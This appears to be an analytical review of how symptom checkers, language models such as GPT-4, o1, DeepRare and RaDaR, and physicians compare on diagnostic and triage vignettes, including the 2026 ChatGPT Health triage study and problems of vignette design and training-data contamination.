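The findings helped at every level of urgency, but ten cases per level are too few to establish that they helped more at one level than another. Among the emergencies, ChatGPT correctly diagnosed appendicitis and meningitis only with the findings. Without them, it had called the appendicitis gastroenteritis, and the meningitis history contained only headache and fever. In the middle group, it needed the findings for cellulitis, a skin infection, and for otitis media. Doctors diagnose otitis media by looking at the eardrum, and this history mentioned only cold symptoms. A 2026 study of ChatGPT Health also compared its triage of cases with and without findings.

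### Which way the omission biases each kind of case

In the 2015 vignettes, ten of the 15 cases at each level of urgency met the Japanese team's criteria, so minor cases lost findings about as often as urgent ones. This gives limited support to the idea that leaving out findings hides physicians' advantage mainly in emergencies, where a heart tracing or a rigid abdomen can settle the diagnosis.

The effect on the physicians' lead depends on who would have benefited:

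lead with findings = lead on history alone + physicians' gain from the findings − the tool's gain from the findings

Patients cannot report guarding or the state of an eardrum, so this estimate assumes that examination findings would not have helped the symptom checkers of 2015. Physicians could have gained more on low-acuity cases, where 34.7% of their first answers were wrong, than on high-acuity ones, where 20.9% were. If the findings had corrected half of their errors at each level, the physicians' lead would have grown from 55 to 65 points on emergencies and from 25 to 42 on minor cases. The difference between the two leads would have shrunk from 30 points to 23, which would mean that leaving out the findings exaggerated the effect of acuity.

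Leaving out examination and test findings could have hidden part of that effect only if the findings would have corrected physicians' errors on emergencies at more than 1.7 times the rate on minor cases (34.7 ÷ 20.9). This is possible. Adding the findings corrected both of ChatGPT's errors on emergencies and one of its two errors on self-care cases, but four errors are too few to settle the question. History-only vignettes most likely understate physicians' lead over patient-facing tools at both urgency levels, but they could make the difference in that lead between the levels look either larger or smaller than it is.

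The lack of examination findings and test results may also help to explain why physicians did better on serious and uncommon conditions than on minor and common ones. From the history alone, ChatGPT recognised malaria, acute liver failure, haemolytic uraemic syndrome (a kidney complication of some gut infections) and tick-borne Rocky Mountain spotted fever. It failed on a middle-ear infection, a sore throat and a case of *Salmonella* food poisoning. Written cases of exotic diseases tend to include a giveaway such as a trip abroad or a tick bite, whereas ordinary infections look alike without an examination or laboratory test. If physicians had the same difficulty, leaving out the findings reduced their accuracy most on common, minor illness. This is only suggestive, because it rests on a few cases and one model, and the vignettes had been public for years before that model was trained.

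Sometimes the omission puts the tool at a disadvantage. Current language models can use laboratory results if somebody supplies them, and ChatGPT's accuracy rose by 17 points when the Japanese team included them. A history-only test could therefore underrate a model that works inside a hospital with access to the patient's record. Even there, somebody has to obtain the findings. Andrew Fine told Doyle that an algorithm could not compete with a clinician on its own because it would rely on a clinician to enter the examination findings.

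### Equal information is not equal working conditions

Giving physicians and symptom checkers the same text takes away different things from each. A physician normally decides what to ask next, examines the patient, orders tests, looks things up and can ask the patient to return later. In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Symptom Checkers*, the three physicians had to answer without consulting any reference, which the Avey team described as mimicking a live session as closely as possible. But many doctors do look things up, and a symptom checker is itself a reference work.

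Symptom checkers lose the benefit of asking questions when they are tested on vignettes, which often don't contain the answers. The appendicitis case given to ChatGPT, for example, didn't say whether the pain had moved. Pain that starts around the navel and moves to the lower right is typical of appendicitis, and the Japanese team suggested building a question about it into AI systems. Babylon's mock consultations used scripted patients who could answer questions, but most studies have had no one in that role.

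When a written case doesn't answer a symptom checker's question, clinicians tend to fill the gap from their own judgement, while laypeople guess or ignore the question, according to Kopka and Feufel. In the study by Jones and Jones, the typist was one of the pair, an emergency physician. If a tool required an answer, the physician replied as a typical patient with the target disease would, which gave the tool a clue to the diagnosis. Jones and Jones acknowledge that the non-clinicians who typed in cases for the 2015 audit may have accidentally given answers that counted against the right disease.

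The effect of the typing could be large. Jones and Jones found the right disease among WebMD's first three diagnoses in 28 of 30 cases, or 93%. Two years earlier, Ada's study had put WebMD at 35.5%. The typing accounts for an unknown part of that gap, because the vignettes differed, the tool may have changed, and Jones and Jones used only diseases that their own product covered.

### Textbook wording and single answers

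Case writers usually start from the diagnosis, so they include details that support it. To measure the effect of this, Chishti and colleagues tested their own program and six doctors on highly specific, moderately specific and non-specific versions of their 15 fevers. Recall, in the last two columns, is the share of cases of each disease that a doctor or the program correctly identified. It must count only the first diagnosis here, since it is far below top-3 accuracy.

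| Presentation | Program, top-3 | Doctors, top-3 | Program, recall | Doctors, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly specific | 100% | 82% | 81% | 75% |
| Moderately specific | 83% | 65% | 60% | 52% |
| Non-specific | 72% | 49% | 17% | 36% |

The doctors and the program both did worse as the descriptions became vaguer. The program's recall was 6 points higher than the doctors' on the clearest cases but 19 points lower on the vaguest, so which of them ranked higher on a test would depend on how clear its descriptions were. The program kept its lead on top-3 accuracy throughout, but that measure favors it because its developers had built it around the same 15 diseases used in the cases, and three guesses cover a fifth of them.

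Vignettes also need one right answer, which the text does not always justify. Jones and Jones thought the history did not adequately support the official diagnosis in two of their 30 simplified cases. Two more cases only implied a diagnosis, and another two implied a pair of linked diseases. Six of the 30 cases were therefore questionable, and each case accounts for more than 3 percentage points of the accuracy score.

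It is also not always clear which answers should count as correct. The three physicians who marked answers for the Japanese team rejected "acute gastroenteritis, likely due to food poisoning" for the *Salmonella* case and "upper respiratory tract infection" for a sore throat, but accepted "acute sinusitis" for a case whose official answer was a viral upper respiratory infection. The team concedes that the two rejected answers could have passed under other criteria. This problem is most common with minor infections, because their names overlap and their treatment is often the same. Physicians scored 65% on low-acuity cases in 2016, and some of the answers marked wrong may have been good enough to guide the patient's care.

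### Vignettes from real patients

In *Evaluating self-triage accuracy of laypeople, symptom-assessment apps, and large language models*, Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024) replaced the invented patients with real ones. They collected two weeks of posts from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified physicians answer medical questions, and drew posts at random until they had 45, using quotas to keep the mix of symptoms close to what people enter into a symptom checker. They excluded posts that depended on a photograph, contained details such as blood values, or came from people who had already seen a clinician about the problem. They corrected typing errors and standardised units but left the wording otherwise unchanged. Two physicians agreed on how urgently each person needed care. The team calls this sampling method RepVig.

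They compared triage accuracy on the new cases with accuracy on the 2015 set, for members of the public, 12 symptom checkers and five language models from 2023:

| | Public, 2015 set | Public, real posts | Symptom checkers, 2015 set | Symptom checkers, real posts | Language models, 2015 set | Language models, real posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 61% | 62% | 49% | 68% | 58% | 68% |
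| Emergency | 68% | 79% | 54% | 75% | 67% | 50% |
| Non-emergency | 68% | 73% | 61% | 76% | 88% | 95% |
| Self-care | 47% | 35% | 32% | 47% | 19% | 6% |

These percentages work out to two emergencies, 30 non-emergencies and 13 self-care cases among the real posts. Someone who answered "see a doctor, but not urgently" every time would have scored 67%, about the same as the symptom checkers and the language models. If the language models had been as accurate at each urgency level as they were on the 2015 set, the new mix of cases alone would have raised their overall score from 58% to 67%, so almost none of their improvement came from the cases being real.

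The same calculation raises the symptom checkers' accuracy only from 49% to 52%, and the rest of their rise reflects higher accuracy at every level. Some of this higher accuracy may come from the marking, because two students entered every case and Kopka and colleagues counted it as solved if either got the right advice. The two often got different advice. Over-triage made up 53% of the errors in one student's results and 74% in the other's.

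The ranking of the tools also changed. Drugs.com fell from first place to seventh and Ada from second to sixth, while Healthwise rose from fifth to joint first. The top eight tools on the new cases were within 6 points of one another, so chance could explain much of this change. The change is still a good reason not to choose a symptom checker based on one set of 45 vignettes.

A serious drawback of real posts is that nobody knows what was wrong with the people who wrote them. The reference answers are two physicians' opinions of the same text, which suits triage but not diagnosis. The posts also lack answers to a tool's follow-up questions, and Kopka and colleagues consider it unethical and impractical to interview people with urgent symptoms to get them. Kopka and colleagues tested no physicians, so their results don't show whether the 2016 pattern would hold for patients' own descriptions.

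### The SCARF framework

Kopka and Feufel turned this and related work into a procedure, the Symptom Checker Accuracy Reporting Framework (SCARF). An evaluator first defines who will use the tool and for what decision, then samples cases from that situation and has two panels of physicians decide the correct answers. The evaluator next tests the cases on a few tools to find and remove faulty vignettes, those on which the generally better tools do no better than the rest. At least two people then enter every remaining case into every tool, using only information in the text and choosing "not sure" where they can. The advice most of them receive counts as the tool's answer. The evaluator reports how closely the people entering the cases agreed, along with accuracy at each level of urgency, the safety of the advice and the share of cases each tool answered.

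Kopka and Feufel recommend taking the tools that score best on written cases and testing them with users who make their own decisions, then in clinical trials with patients. They regard written cases as an inexpensive way to screen out poor tools before such trials.

Some of the rules need more work. If two typists disagree, there is no majority to settle the result. Removing vignettes that the better tools get wrong could also remove the most instructive ones, such as a heart attack with unusual symptoms. Kopka and Feufel acknowledge that their framework does not specifically cover atypical illness. They designed it for triage and say that diagnosis would need further rules, such as when to count an answer as matching the reference.

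The minimum of 45 vignettes, chosen for convenience, conflicts with the aim of a realistic mix. If emergencies are as rare as in the Reddit sample, 45 vignettes would include about two. Measuring an accuracy of about 80% on emergencies to within 10 percentage points takes roughly 60 emergencies, which at that rate would require nearly 1,400 vignettes. It would take far less work to collect extra emergencies deliberately, report them separately and give them less weight in the overall score.

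### The case for vignettes

Despite these limitations, vignettes allow comparisons that would be very hard to make with patients. Twenty-five physicians and 19 symptom checkers can all assess the same written case of appendicitis, but they could not all assess a girl waiting for surgery. Nobody is harmed if a tool wrongly recommends rest and fluids for a written case. The case writer also knows the intended diagnosis, whereas some of Hampton and colleagues' patients still had no diagnosis after two months.

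Cases that give only the patient's history are also realistic for some purposes. Someone deciding at home whether to seek care has no test results, and neither does a doctor on the telephone. The simplified appendicitis case is close to what a parent would know when making that decision, so it is fair to leave out the abdominal signs, even though this makes the case harder.

Chishti and colleagues argue that the quality of the vignettes stops mattering in a large enough sample, since a poor description handicaps doctors and tools alike. Their own results contradict this, because vaguer descriptions reduced their program's recall far more than the doctors'. More convincingly, they cite an analysis by Evans and colleagues, which concluded that vignettes can closely reflect how clinicians behave in practice. That supports using written cases to measure physicians, but the corresponding evidence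 for a symptom checker has to come from patients who type in their own symptoms.

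## Language models on rare and difficult cases, 2023 to 2026

The day after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Ito, Kadomatsu and colleagues gave it the 45 vignettes from the 2015 audit. *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4* (2023) reports that the model's first diagnosis was right in 44 cases and the consensus of three physicians was right in 41.

| Urgency | GPT-4 | Consensus of three physicians |
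|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 14 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Non-emergency | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Self-care | 15 of 15 | 14 of 15 |

The steep effect of urgency seen in 2016 does not appear in this paper. GPT-4 was two cases ahead on emergencies and one ahead on self-care cases, differences that could easily be due to chance. The paper's tables are also inconsistent about whether GPT-4's single error was on an emergency or a self-care case.

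The physicians' 91% is well above the 72.1% of 2016, but these physicians had several advantages. Their score was for a consensus, which removes many individual errors. If three physicians are each right 72.1% of the time and err independently, a majority of them will be right in 81% of cases. The sample case printed by Ito and colleagues also includes the patient's pulse and an abdominal examination, and the marking was fairly generous, accepting pneumonia for a flare-up of chronic lung disease. The history-only test from Chiba University Hospital is closer to the conditions of 2016. GPT-4 got 23 of its 30 cases right, or 77%. With so few cases, that is statistically indistinguishable from the physicians' 72.1% in 2016, but it is far above the old symptom checkers' 34%.

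Some of the physicians' errors fit Andrew Fine's suggestion that training conditions doctors to look for rare and dangerous diseases. They diagnosed ordinary mouth ulcers as Behçet's disease, a rare inflammatory disorder, and constipation as intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another. They also had trouble with Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a disease of the Americas that a physician in Japan has little reason to expect.

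### Cases in the training data

The 45 vignettes had been public since 2015, so GPT-4's training data may have included them. If so, the model's score partly measures memorization. Researchers call this contamination, and it is hard to rule out because developers seldom publish their training data.

GPT-4 matched only 30 of the 45 agreed triage levels, so it probably had not memorised the whole answer key. It could still have learned individual cases from the teaching materials that the 2015 team used.

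Later studies have reduced the risk that a model saw the test cases during training. Researchers can compare its accuracy on cases published before and after its training data ends, use unpublished cases, or take records directly from a hospital. Some reword published cases, but this protects less because the combination of findings stays the same.

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared the accuracy of OpenAI's o1-preview on cases published before and after its training data ended in October 2023. The model listed the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of the earlier cases (87 of 109) and 73.5% of the later ones (25 of 34). The difference was not significant, but the test was weak. These counts give a 95% interval for the difference of roughly −10 to +23 points. Memorisation could therefore have raised the score on the earlier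 cases considerably without being detected, so the 73.5% on later cases is the safer estimate of the model's accuracy.

In *MeDxAgent*, a 2026 study from Microsoft Research India and two other institutions, Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues gave GPT-4o complete case descriptions from two collections of published case reports. It correctly diagnosed 92.0% of the cases in one collection and 31.7% in the other. The researchers suggest that the first collection may have been in the training data. The second may also simply be harder.

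Contamination matters especially for rare diseases because so many of the available test cases come from journals. A model that has trained on the only three published reports of a disease will do well on a test drawn from those reports, but may do much worse on a new patient with the disease.

### o1 on difficult cases

Brodeur and colleagues ran five experiments on written cases and a sixth on hospital records. The first written cases were 143 case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which a physician reasons through a difficult hospital case to reach a diagnosis. Researchers have tested diagnostic programs on these conferences since the 1950s. The cases include examination and test results, so they are much more detailed than the 2016 vignettes.

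o1-preview put the correct diagnosis first in 52% of the conferences and somewhere in its list in 78.3%. Under looser marking, which also counts close or merely helpful suggestions, the second figure rises to 97.9%. On 101 of the cases that physicians had attempted for an earlier study, the model was more accurate than the physicians on both the first diagnosis and the first ten. It also chose the right next test in 87.5% of 136 cases, judged against what the patients' doctors had done.

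Three of the other experiments reused cases and physicians' scores from earlier research:

| Task | Cases | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write-ups of reasoning with a perfect score | 20 | 98% | 59% | 35% (attending physicians), 22% (residents) |
| Decisions about treatment and next steps, median score | 5 | 89% | 42% | 34% |
| Diagnostic reasoning on unpublished cases, median score | 6 | 97% | 92% | 74% |

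The scoring in the first row gives credit for explaining the reasoning clearly, which language models are very good at, so the result is weak evidence of accuracy. The third row matters more because its cases, which date from a 1994 study of diagnostic software, have been kept private since then so that nobody could train on them. The model's estimated lead over physicians was 20.2 points, but with six cases the 95% interval ran from −0.4 to 40.9.

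In the fifth experiment, o1-preview estimated the chance of disease before and after a test in five primary care cases, and the team compared its estimates with those of 553 clinicians. It did about as well as GPT-4, and the clinicians' estimates varied far more. Its clearest advantage was in estimating the chance of reduced blood flow to the heart after a test result.

For 18 cases, the team had a list of diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, and measured what share of them o1-preview named from the patient's first presentation alone. The median was 92%, not significantly higher than for attending physicians, residents or GPT-4. The model's advantage was much less clear on these urgent conditions than on the other tasks.

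All the comparisons with physicians are also weakened by a difference in marking. Members of the research team marked o1-preview's answers, while the physicians' scores came from earlier studies with other markers. Slightly more generous marking could account for some of o1-preview's lead, but could hardly account for the 55-point lead on treatment decisions.

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) was an earlier version of the same work. The word "superhuman" does not appear in the title or abstract of the *Science* version.

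### Seventy-six emergency patients

The sixth experiment avoided most of these problems. The team randomly selected 76 patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and took the text of their records at three points: triage on arrival, the first assessment by an emergency physician, and admission to a ward or intensive care. At each point, o1 and two attending physicians in internal medicine listed up to five diagnoses. Two other attending physicians marked the lists without knowing who or what had written them. When asked to guess the source, one answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%.

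The table gives the share of patients for whom a list contained the correct diagnosis or something very close to it.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 | o1's lead over the physicians' average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% | 14 |
| First assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% | 15 |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% | 7 |

At triage, o1 was right or nearly right for 51 patients, while the two physicians were for 42 and 38. Its lead was about the same at the first assessment but had halved by admission, when o1 was only two patients ahead of the better physician. The differences were statistically significant only at the first two stages.

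Physicians gained more from the extra information than o1 did. Their average accuracy rose by 22 points between triage and admission, while o1's rose by 14. This supports the concern that tests with little information put physicians at a disadvantage, although the additional findings only narrowed o1's lead.

The triage result is also relevant to the argument that physicians' main strength is suspecting a serious disease before there is much evidence. At triage the record contains little and nobody has told the reader that the case is unusual, yet the model still did better than the physicians. But these patients were ill enough to be admitted, unlike people with everyday complaints, and the results do not separate common diseases from uncommon ones. The scoring also did not penalize false alarms, so a list could include four alarming but irrelevant diseases without losing credit.

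Two physicians are a small sample, and both were internists reading emergency records. They could not see how ill the patient looked or ask questions. The two markers gave the same score to only 54% of the lists, though many of their disagreements may have been too small to change whether a list counted as right. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, who researches machine learning at the University of Surrey, criticised the press release for saying that the model had outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions. The model had given second opinions and had not made decisions about anyone's care. Smithsonian Magazine quoted Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior researchers, stressing that the model coped with the messy data of a real emergency department. This is an advance on most of this literature, which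 uses tidy cases.

OpenAI released o1 in December 2024 and has since replaced it with stronger models. Physicians' accuracy will change more slowly, so repeating the experiment today with a current model would probably show a larger advantage for the model.

### DeepRare and experienced physicians

The closest comparison of physicians and machines on formally rare diseases is a study of DeepRare, which *Nature* published in February 2026. DeepRare is a language model that uses more than 40 specialised tools and sources, including databases of rare diseases, and checks its conclusions before ranking possible diagnoses. According to *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), it covers 3,134 diseases and accepts free text, coded symptoms or genetic data.

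The physicians' test used 163 cases. Global Genes' *AI System Has Potential to Shorten Rare Disease Diagnostic Odyssey* (2026) reports that five physicians, each with at least ten years' experience of rare disease, worked from the same coded symptom profiles as DeepRare. The physicians could use search engines but not AI.

| | DeepRare | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis first | 64.4% | 54.6% |
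| Correct diagnosis in the first five | 78.5% | 65.6% |

The lead on the first diagnosis amounts to 16 cases. Treating the two scores as independent gives a 95% interval of about −1 to 20 points, so this result alone is not conclusive. The 13-point lead on the first five diagnoses is more certain.

DeepRare and the doctors received the same information, but the task was less familiar to the doctors. A coded profile is a list of standard terms, such as "seizures" and "short stature", that doesn't describe how the illness developed. DeepRare's tools normally take such lists as input, but doctors rarely have to diagnose anyone from one.

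A model's diagnostic accuracy can fall sharply when it receives only coded symptoms instead of full clinical notes. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes RaDaR, a fairly small language model that competes with DeepRare and reads ordinary clinical notes. Its developers tested it on records from three Chinese hospitals, first with the full text and then with only the coded symptoms. The share of patients whose correct disease was among its first five diagnoses fell from 67% to 35% at one hospital, from 73% to 29% at another and from 84% to 56% at the third. DeepRare scored 21 to 35 points below RaDaR's full-text results on the same records, partly because the automatic coding had lost or distorted important details. RaDaR's developers ran this comparison, so it may favour their system, but the drop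 in RaDaR's own score is good evidence that the codes leave out a lot. Physicians who rely on the details in full notes may lose just as much accuracy when given only codes, in which case DeepRare's lead over them would shrink or disappear with full notes.

The cases were also all rare diseases, and the physicians specialized in them, so nobody had to suspect a rare disease in a patient who looked ordinary. DeepRare might do poorly at this too, because specialists who reviewed 200 of its errors found that it most often gave too much weight to nonspecific symptoms or confused diseases that look alike. BMJ's *Reasoning Based AI in Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) called the system a conceptual advance but noted that its clinical impact was unproven.

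### RaDaR as an aid to physicians

Chen and colleagues also ran a randomised trial to see whether RaDaR would help doctors. They recruited 84 physicians in neurology, internal medicine and paediatrics from 28 hospitals, and gave each five rare-disease cases from their own specialty. Both groups could search the internet, but only one could also consult RaDaR. Seventy-six of the physicians finished the trial.

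| | Internet only (40 physicians) | Internet and RaDaR (36 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without any help | 11.5% | 13.3% |
| Correct with help | 28.0% | 49.4% |
| Average time with help | 3.7 minutes | 3.8 minutes |

RaDaR raised diagnostic accuracy by 21 percentage points over internet search alone (95% interval 11 to 32) and took no extra time. That is about one more correct diagnosis for a physician with five cases.

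Physicians using RaDaR were more likely to give the right diagnosis, but also more likely to give a wrong one with high confidence. They were highly confident in 66% of their wrong answers, compared with 27% for physicians without RaDaR, though they had fewer wrong answers overall. As a share of all answers, confident errors made up 33% with RaDaR (about 60 of 180) and about 20% without it (39 of 200). These errors could harm patients if confidence stops a doctor from ordering another test or asking a colleague.

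The RaDaR trial's result contrasts with the earlier GPT-4 studies that Brodeur and colleagues used for comparison. In those studies, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on the unpublished diagnostic cases and those without it scored 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Doctors may be more willing to accept a suggestion when they have no good idea of their own, as was evidently the case for most doctors in the RaDaR trial.

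RaDaR's developers also tested whether it could raise suspicion of a rare disease earlier. They used it to generate up to ten diagnoses after each visit for 113 patients whose doctors had needed several visits to suspect the right disease. Its list included the disease before the doctors had recorded any suspicion of it in 61% of patients, at the same visit in 26%, and never in 13%. On average, RaDaR was 1.9 months ahead of the doctors.

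This comes closer than DeepRare's cases to testing whether a rare disease would be suspected, but the comparison favors RaDaR. RaDaR could name ten diseases at every visit, whereas a doctor might consider a disease without writing it down. Everyone in the sample also turned out to have a rare disease. Nobody measured how often RaDaR would suggest one for a patient with nothing unusual, and with ten suggestions per visit it could do so very often.

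### Accuracy as diseases get rarer

Language models still do much worse on the rarest diseases. In August 2026, Jiang and colleagues tested models on coded findings from 2,000 patients in published reports and sorted the results by how common each disease is. They defined "ultra-rare" diseases as those affecting fewer than 1 person in 100,000. Their less rare group starts at that rate, so it also includes many diseases far rarer than those in the 2016 vignettes.

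| System | Less rare, top-1 | Ultra-rare, top-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (small) | 40.1% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (small) | 39.2% | 4.6% |
| Baichuan-M2 32B (medical) | 46.9% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (large) | 40.5% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (large, with reasoning) | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| Program that matches findings to disease profiles | 31.4% | 25.6% |

Most of the eight small models scored 33% to 41% on the less rare diseases, and none exceeded 4.6% on the ultra-rare ones. Model size helped most on the ultra-rare diseases. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was more than three times as accurate as a small model on these, but no better on the less rare ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest accuracy on the ultra-rare diseases, at 22.4%, but this is slightly inflated because it returned answers for only 849 of the 939 cases and the missing ones were harder.

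A few diseases with many patients exaggerate the drop in accuracy. When each disease counts equally, the small models are still two to six times as accurate on the less rare group, instead of about nine to 25 times.

Small models cannot solve this by answering only when they are sure. Suppose a model diagnoses 46 of 1,000 patients correctly and answers only for the 100 about whom it is most confident. Even if it picks those patients perfectly, at most 46 of its 100 answers can be right. In general,

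highest possible accuracy when answering = accuracy on all cases ÷ share of cases answered

up to a maximum of 100%. A model with 22.4% accuracy could in principle be right every time on a tenth of its cases. In practice, the small models' stated confidence remained much too high on ultra-rare diseases.

The profile-matching program in the last row lost only 6 points between the two groups. This suggests that the findings often contain enough information to identify an ultra-rare disease, and that language models fail to use it. However, the disease profiles and the test cases come partly from the same literature. The 25.6% figure excludes findings that were added to the profile solely from the patient's own case report, and a stricter version of that check lowers it to 5.2%.

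A lack of training material may explain some of the models' decline, but perhaps not all of it. The published case reports used to train RaDaR covered only 3.5% of diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million. Its developers had other language models write artificial cases from disease databases, which raised coverage to 33%. In a smaller version of the model, this improved accuracy on those diseases by about 7 points. But Jiang and colleagues found that ultra-rare diseases remained harder to diagnose than less rare ones that appeared about equally often in text, though they had too few matched diseases to be sure.

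Eiz AlDin and colleagues found similarly low accuracy in hospital notes, where findings from the rare disease are mixed with those from the patient's other conditions. Their best model, Llama 3.3 70B, ranked the correct rare disease first in about 20% of cases. A version of Llama that other developers had trained further on medical text did so in only 9%. The models tended to succeed when the patient's findings resembled the textbook description and fail when the overlap was weak, even though nearly every patient had at least one typical finding. The findings came from discharge summaries, which doctors write after most of the investigation is over, so the task would have been harder on the patient's first day in hospital.

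Diagnosis is harder still when the model has to ask for the information. More than half of the diagnoses in Sanghvi and colleagues' 4,421 cases are rare diseases. Across the whole set, GPT-4o was right in 66.8% of cases when it had the full description and 47.1% when it had to question a simulated patient. A system with separate components for summarising the conversation and looking for missing evidence reached 57.4%, recovering about half of the loss.

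Accuracy was 52.8% when the questions began to focus on the leading candidate diagnoses at the tenth question, but fell to 34.7% when they did so from the second. Focusing early tended to direct the questions towards a weak first idea, similar to the error of the physicians who described settling too soon on a common, harmless diagnosis. Suspecting a rare disease seems to depend partly on not narrowing the list too early, and this language model needed explicit instructions to wait.

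Jiang and colleagues, Eiz AlDin and colleagues and the DeepRare team each used different cases, so their percentages cannot be compared directly. None of them tested the leading proprietary models of late 2026. Stronger models have so far improved most on the rarest diseases, so the newest ones may well have further narrowed the gap between rare and common diseases.

### The physicians' lead on uncommon cases

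On tests where physicians and software both work from text, the physicians' lead on uncommon cases has reversed. In 2016, physicians led the average symptom checker by 47 points on uncommon conditions. By 2026, DeepRare was 10 points ahead of experienced physicians on rare diseases, and o1-preview had outscored physicians on some of the hardest cases a medical journal publishes.

Better software explains most of this, but the cases also became much harder for physicians. In 2016, physicians correctly diagnosed 75.5% of the uncommon vignettes, a slightly higher share than for the common ones. Rare-disease specialists with search engines correctly diagnosed 54.6% of DeepRare's cases, and the less specialised physicians in the RaDaR trial correctly diagnosed about 12% unaided. The cases and formats differ too much for these figures to show a trend. Still, whatever helped physicians with uncommon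 conditions in 2016, whether knowledge or an expectation of exam-style cases, evidently does not help with diseases that most of them have never seen.

Accuracy falls with rarity for both physicians and machines, but it is unclear whose falls faster. If physicians' accuracy does, the machines' lead is largest on the rarest diseases, the opposite of the 2016 pattern. Physicians could still be ahead on ultra-rare diseases if the machines' accuracy falls faster, since even DeepSeek-V4-Pro named fewer than one in four of these. To find out, researchers would have to give physicians and a current model the same unpublished cases, from common to ultra-rare, with full clinical notes and no hint about which cases are unusual.

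## Language models on urgent and minor cases: the 2026 triage studies

A language model can name the right disease and still give bad advice about how soon to seek care. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its chatbot's health feature, on 7 January 2026, and two days later a team led from Mount Sinai in New York began testing its triage. In February, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that ChatGPT Health's advice was least accurate on emergencies and on complaints that people can safely watch at home. Other researchers have since disputed how much of that result came from how the team asked its questions.

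### The ChatGPT Health study

The team wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added objective findings such as vital signs, examination results and laboratory values. Each of the 60 vignettes had 16 variants, which differed in the patient's race and gender, whether family or friends played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance. The team asked each of the resulting 960 questions in a new conversation.

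ChatGPT Health had to explain its advice in at most 150 words, state its confidence and choose one of four letters: monitor at home (A), see a doctor in the next few weeks (B), see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours (C) or go to the emergency department now (D). It had to choose even if it would normally have asked something first. Three physicians on the team had set the correct levels from published guidelines, and they agreed closely (a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). For half of the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The other 30 had a single correct level:

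| Correct advice | Scenarios | Answers | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 4 | 128 | 35.2% | 64.8% | – |
| Doctor within weeks | 4 | 128 | 93.0% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| Doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 160 | 76.9% | 21.9% | 1.2% |
| Emergency department now | 2 | 64 | 48.4% | – | 51.6% |

Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few cases at the extremes. A model that tended to choose the middle letters when it was unsure would produce the same pattern. The symptom checkers of 2015, by contrast, gave their most accurate advice on emergencies.

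The variants mattered mainly in cases where two triage levels were acceptable. When family or friends played down the symptoms, the share of answers that differed from the model's usual advice rose from 3.3% to 13.3%. About half of all shifts were towards less urgent care. Race and gender had no significant effect, but there were too few errors to rule out an effect.

### The emergencies behind the 52%

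According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the tool under-triaged more than half of the cases that physicians considered emergencies. It did so in 33 of 64 answers, and all 64 were about the same two patients.

In one case, a 36-year-old with asthma has wheezed for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with findings, the patient can breathe out at 320 litres a minute, against a personal best of 520, and the carbon dioxide level in the blood is slightly high, an early sign that breathing is failing. In 28 of 32 answers, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, often because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

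The other patient is a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes and early diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. ChatGPT Health under-triaged this case in 5 of 32 answers, although its explanations mentioned ketoacidosis.

After a journal reviewer objected to how few emergencies there were, the team added four textbook ones: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), bacterial meningitis and aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery). ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department for these cases every time.

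| Emergency | Answers | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 32 | 28 (88%) |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 32 | 5 (16%) |
| Four textbook emergencies | 128 | 0 |
| All six | 192 | 33 (17%) |

The 52% is an average of 88% and 16%, so it isn't close to the rate for either patient. The results are good evidence that ChatGPT Health could miss an emergency, and that it missed this particular asthma attack nearly every time. They provide almost no evidence about how often the tool misses emergencies in general.

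The pooled 17% is no better as a general rate, because it depends on how many textbook cases the team added. If they had added ten instead of four, and the tool had triaged them all correctly, the rate would have been 33 of 384, or 9%. The team also collected the extra answers on 27 January, more than two weeks after the others, and OpenAI may have changed the model in between. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT Health recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how an illness is developing. This conclusion is plausible but rests largely on the asthma case, since the tool got ketoacidosis right in 27 of 32 answers.

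Asking about the same patient 32 times adds little information. The usual correction for repeated measurements is

effective number of answers = number of answers ÷ (1 + (answers per patient − 1) × *r*)

where *r* is the correlation between answers about the same patient. If the variants never changed the advice, *r* would be 1 and the 64 answers would count as two. The results for these two patients give an *r* of about 0.67, so the 64 answers are worth about three answers on three different patients. A reviewer of the paper made the same objection without the formula: if the variants hardly affect the output, the team had not really tested the model 960 times.

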